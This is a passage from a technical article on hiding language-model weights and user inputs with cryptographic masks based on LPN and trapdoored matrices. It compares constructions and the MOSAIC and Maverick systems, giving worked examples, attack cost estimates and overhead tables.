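where A and B are random with r columns each, and S is a sparse matrix in which each entry is random with probability μ and otherwise zero. Each column of R is A times a random vector, plus sparse errors, which is exactly what the attacker sees in LPN. If LPN is hard, R therefore looks like a uniformly random matrix. Its rank is no longer low, because S usually has a high rank.

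The correction is (XA)B^T + XS. The second term is cheap because the TEE can skip the zeros in S. Here is the earlier example matrix W with such a mask, modulo 11:

```
      W             A B^T            S            exposed
  3   1   0       1   3   4       0   0   0       4   4   4
  3   0   2   +   2   6   8   +   0   0   0   =   5   6  10
  0   4   1       2   6   8       5   0   0       7  10   9
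```

For the input x = (1, 0, 2), the accelerator returns (7, 2, 0). With A = (1, 2, 2) and B = (1, 3, 4), the TEE computes xA = 5, which gives a low-rank correction of (5, 4, 9). The sparse correction is (10, 0, 0). The TEE subtracts both modulo 11 and gets the correct answer, (3, 9, 2), with no rounding error.

Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, removed a mask that combined a low-rank matrix with a sparse one. In those experiments the rank was small and the sparse matrix stayed the same at every refresh, so it cancelled when the attacker subtracted one exposure from another. An LPN mask has the same form, so to be secure it needs a new sparse matrix S each time and a rank in the hundreds. With a rank that high, any set of rows large enough to reveal the low-rank part almost certainly contains errors.

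With suitable sizes, an LPN mask avoids the main weaknesses of plain low-rank masks. An attacker who knows A can remove a plain low-rank mask by projection, but LPN is assumed to be hard even when the attacker knows A. The TEE can therefore publish A and use it for many layers, as Braverman and Newman do, as long as B and S are new for each one. Refreshing the mask is also safe, because subtracting two exposures of the same weights leaves A(B₁ − B₂)^T + (S₁ − S₂), another low-rank product with sparse errors, roughly twice as many as before.

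### How large the mask has to be

For a square matrix of width n, the correction takes 2rn + μn² multiplications per input row, compared with n² for the layer itself. With n = 4,096, r = 256 and a noise rate μ of 1/16, the low-rank part takes 12.5% as many multiplications as the layer and the sparse part takes 6.25%, about 19% in total.

This mask is too weak. Suppose the attacker already knows the weights in one column, perhaps because fine-tuning left them unchanged, and subtracts them to get the mask. Each of the column's 4,096 entries is then an equation in the same 256 unknowns. The attacker picks 256 equations at random, solves them as if they were exact, and checks the solution against the rest. All 256 are free of errors with probability

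(15/16)^256 ≈ 2^(−24).

The attacker therefore needs about 15 million attempts, or roughly 10^14 multiplications, which should take a modern GPU minutes at most. If the attacker knows several columns, the search is faster because they can try each choice of rows on all of them.

Cryptographers commonly aim for 2^(−128). At the same noise rate, this requires r to be about 1,375, and the correction then takes about 73% as much computation as the full product. The table also gives two choices that require less computation, by the same estimate. The last column assumes that the TEE publishes A and has the accelerator multiply the masked input by A, so the TEE only has to multiply by B^T and handle the sparse part.

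| Width n | Noise rate | Inner dimension r | Chance of an error-free guess | Correction, share of full product | Correction with A published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1/16 | 256 | 2^(−24) | 19% | 13% |
| 4,096 | 1/16 | 1,375 | 2^(−128) | 73% | 40% |
| 4,096 | 1/5 | 398 | 2^(−128) | 39% | 30% |
| 16,384 | 1/10 | 843 | 2^(−128) | 20% | 15% |

A higher noise rate allows a smaller inner dimension, and for a 4,096-wide matrix the best balance is at a rate of about one in five. The overhead falls slowly as matrices get wider. At width 4,096, a mask that is secure under LPN has a far larger overhead than a rank-8 mask, which adds 0.4%.

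Memory is a further problem. At a noise rate of 1/5, S has about 3.4 million non-zero entries, whose values alone take up 13 MB. The 417 matrices of the seven-billion-parameter example would need 5.6 GB, far more than a phone's TEE has. The TEE could regenerate the entries from a short seed, but it would have to do so each time it used the layer.

These figures come from a simple estimate and should not serve as parameters for a real system. Guessing error-free equations is the most obvious attack, but better ones exist. For example, if the arithmetic wraps around at 2^32 instead of a prime, the attacker can keep only the last binary digit of every number. The equations remain valid, but half of the errors disappear because a random error is even half the time. For r = 1,375 and a noise rate of 1/16, this raises the chance of an error-free guess from 2^(−128) to about 2^(−63). However, other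 constructions are considerably more efficient than a single product plus errors.

### Trapdoored matrices

A trapdoored matrix looks random, but anyone who holds its secret key can multiply by it quickly. *Improving Algorithmic Efficiency using Cryptography* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2025) defines it by three conditions: the key gives the exact product for every vector, the computation takes close to n steps for an n by n matrix, and no efficient program can distinguish the matrix from a random one.

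Their basic LPN construction is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse matrix, and multiplying a vector by it takes about n^(3/2) steps. The exponent describes how the number of steps grows with n, so it is of little use for judging a matrix of a particular size. At n = 4,096, setting r = 64 and μ = 1/64 would keep the number of steps to that order, but a random set of 64 equations would contain no errors more than a third of the time.

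Recursion lowers the cost. In AB^T + S, the factor B^T is itself a random matrix, so another low-rank product plus sparse errors can replace it, and so on:

S₁ + A₁(S₂ + A₂(S₃ + …)).

If each bracket looks random, so does the expression around it. Each level of the recursion replaces a large dense multiplication with a smaller dense one and a sparse one. This lets Vaikuntanathan and Zamir use n^(1+ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero, or n times a power of log n under a stronger version of LPN.

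Vaikuntanathan and Zamir wanted to speed up algorithms that use random matrices, such as methods for compressing data. They point out that this relies on LPN in a mild way, because the pseudorandom matrices only have to work like truly random ones in an ordinary algorithm that isn't designed to tell the two apart. A model owner needs larger parameters because a thief would be trying to tell them apart.

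Braverman and Newman designed their protocol for such an opponent. A client sends a server one masked matrix, then a stream of masked vectors or matrices to multiply by it. The client publishes the A factors so the server can multiply the masked inputs by them. The sparse errors cancel exactly, so the client gets the correct product. If LPN is hard, even a server that departs from the protocol learns nothing about the secret inputs, and the client can catch false results with checks that take little computation.

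The parameters were chosen to give 128-bit security under published estimates of the best attacks on LPN, and the protocol was timed on a single core of an AMD desktop processor. The table shows the client's time as a share of the time it would need to compute the product on its own.

| Matrix width | Multiplying by a vector | Multiplying by a square matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1,025 | 109% | 308% |
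| 2,049 | 62% | 216% |
| 4,097 | 11% | 130% |
| 8,193 | 6% | 59% |
| 16,385 | 4% | 39% |

For a single vector, the client saves most of its time once the width reaches about 4,000. Some of the jump between the second and third rows probably comes from slower memory access rather than saved arithmetic, since the unprotected product took eleven times as long with only four times as many multiplications.

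The client saves much less when multiplying two matrices, because processors handle large dense products much more efficiently than sparse ones. This matters for language models, which process a prompt as a matrix but generate the answer one vector at a time. At a width of 4,097, a client with a prompt of equal length would finish sooner by doing the multiplication itself. The times also exclude moving data between the TEE and the GPU, which took most of the running time in the prototypes that used both.

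Other constructions try to avoid the large key. Benhamouda, Chen and colleagues describe one in *Encrypted Matrix-Vector Products from Secret Dual Codes* (2025). A client uploads an encrypted matrix, keeps only a short key, and can then send any number of encrypted vectors. The scheme hides the matrix with a secret error-correcting code and the vectors with its dual, a code whose vectors are all perpendicular to those of the first. It also adds noise to prevent algebraic attacks. Braverman and Newman judge this approach faster up to a width of about 2,048 and their own faster from about 4,096, though the two groups used different arithmetic. The scheme's security also rests on a newer assumption, a variant of learning subspace with noise. Benhamouda and colleagues have already revised their paper to include a slightly better attack, without changing their general conjectures.

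A third approach builds the matrix from many simple steps. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) studies matrices made by repeatedly adding a multiple of one coordinate to another. Anyone who knows the steps can replay them, or undo them in reverse order, with two operations per step. The claim that a short sequence of these steps looks random is still a conjecture. *Trapdoored Clifford Operators and Applications* (2026) obtains a fast inverse from a structured version of LPN. A fast inverse would remove the main computational burden of the dense mixing schemes, in which the TEE has to invert a large secret matrix. It would not stop the leaks that occur even with perfectly random mixing, such as the rank of W.

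Most of these constructions need a finite field. For real numbers, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir use a long series of random rotations, each acting on two coordinates, and introduce a new assumption that the result looks random. An additive mask of this kind would still have a typical size, so the owner would again have to trade numerical precision for secrecy.

### MOSAIC

MOSAIC hides both the model and the customer's inputs. It is meant for a data centre where a trusted GPU sends work to untrusted ones. Cohen and colleagues describe its masks as low-rank factors plus noise, so their limits on masks of strictly bounded rank may not apply to MOSAIC.

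Its outputs retain Gaussian noise, and its security rests on both LWE and LPN, according to *Maverick*, a September 2026 paper on a competing system. LWE errors are difficult to remove because they change every entry of the mask, so computing XE, where E is the error matrix, takes as much work as the layer itself. If the errors are small enough, a system can leave XE in the result, but this makes the result approximate. LPN errors are large but rare, so the TEE can subtract them exactly.

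For Qwen2.5-72B, MOSAIC uses three untrusted GPUs, and the trusted GPU spends 43 milliseconds on each token. If each masked weight takes four bytes, the masked weights of this 72-billion-parameter model fill about 288 GB, twice what the unmasked model needs in a 16-bit format. Masked weights look random, so the untrusted GPUs cannot compress them.

### Maverick, and what secret weights would change

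*Maverick* solves an easier problem, because its model is public and only the customer's inputs are secret. To hide an input x from a server that multiplies it by a public weight matrix W, the client proceeds as follows, with vectors written as columns:

1. Before any input arrives, somebody computes the table P = WG, where G is the public matrix of an error-correcting code. Anyone can check the table.
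2. For each input, the client draws a new sparse vector e and sends x + Ge to the server.
3. The server returns Wx + WGe.
4. The client computes WGe as Pe, which only involves the few columns of P where e is not zero, and subtracts it.

The assumption, called *dual LPN*, is that Ge looks random even to someone who knows G. It is equivalent to the LPN problem for matching codes. The client also checks the server's results using a similar table.

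For a matrix of width 16,384, the client took 7.27 milliseconds to hide the input and check the result, compared with 135 milliseconds for the product itself. On Qwen2.5-72B, Maverick generated text 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC with a single untrusted GPU, and its trusted side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per word fragment. These times exclude mask preparation, which Maverick does in advance and MOSAIC does during the request. MOSAIC also protects the weights, so the two systems do not provide equivalent protection.

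Maverick works modulo a 31-bit prime, so it converts weights and inputs to integers in a way that prevents any result from wrapping around. The client converts the results back to decimal numbers after each product and to integers again before the next, so the integers do not grow from layer to layer. The conversion changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4. A mask on the weights would add no further error, because it cancels exactly in a finite field.

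If the weights were secret, the table P could not be public, because G is known and has more columns than rows, so anyone with P could solve WG = P for W. The owner could instead publish the table for W + R, which the attacker already sees. With that table, Maverick's method would remove the input mask without change, and its check on the server would also work. The TEE would still have to compute the correction XR, so R would have to be a trapdoored mask such as AB^T + S. R could also be code-based, with a public matrix G multiplied by a secret sparse one. The accelerator would then multiply the masked inputs by G, and the TEE would do only the sparse multiplication. Braverman and Newman considered this for their protocol and found that it would double the server's work, so they recommend it only for the last level of the recursion.

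The weight mask R can stay the same until the weights change, but every input needs a new mask, as in *Slalom*. The seven-billion-parameter example has 417 matrices, so each word fragment could need up to 417 new input masks, or somewhat fewer where matrices share an input.
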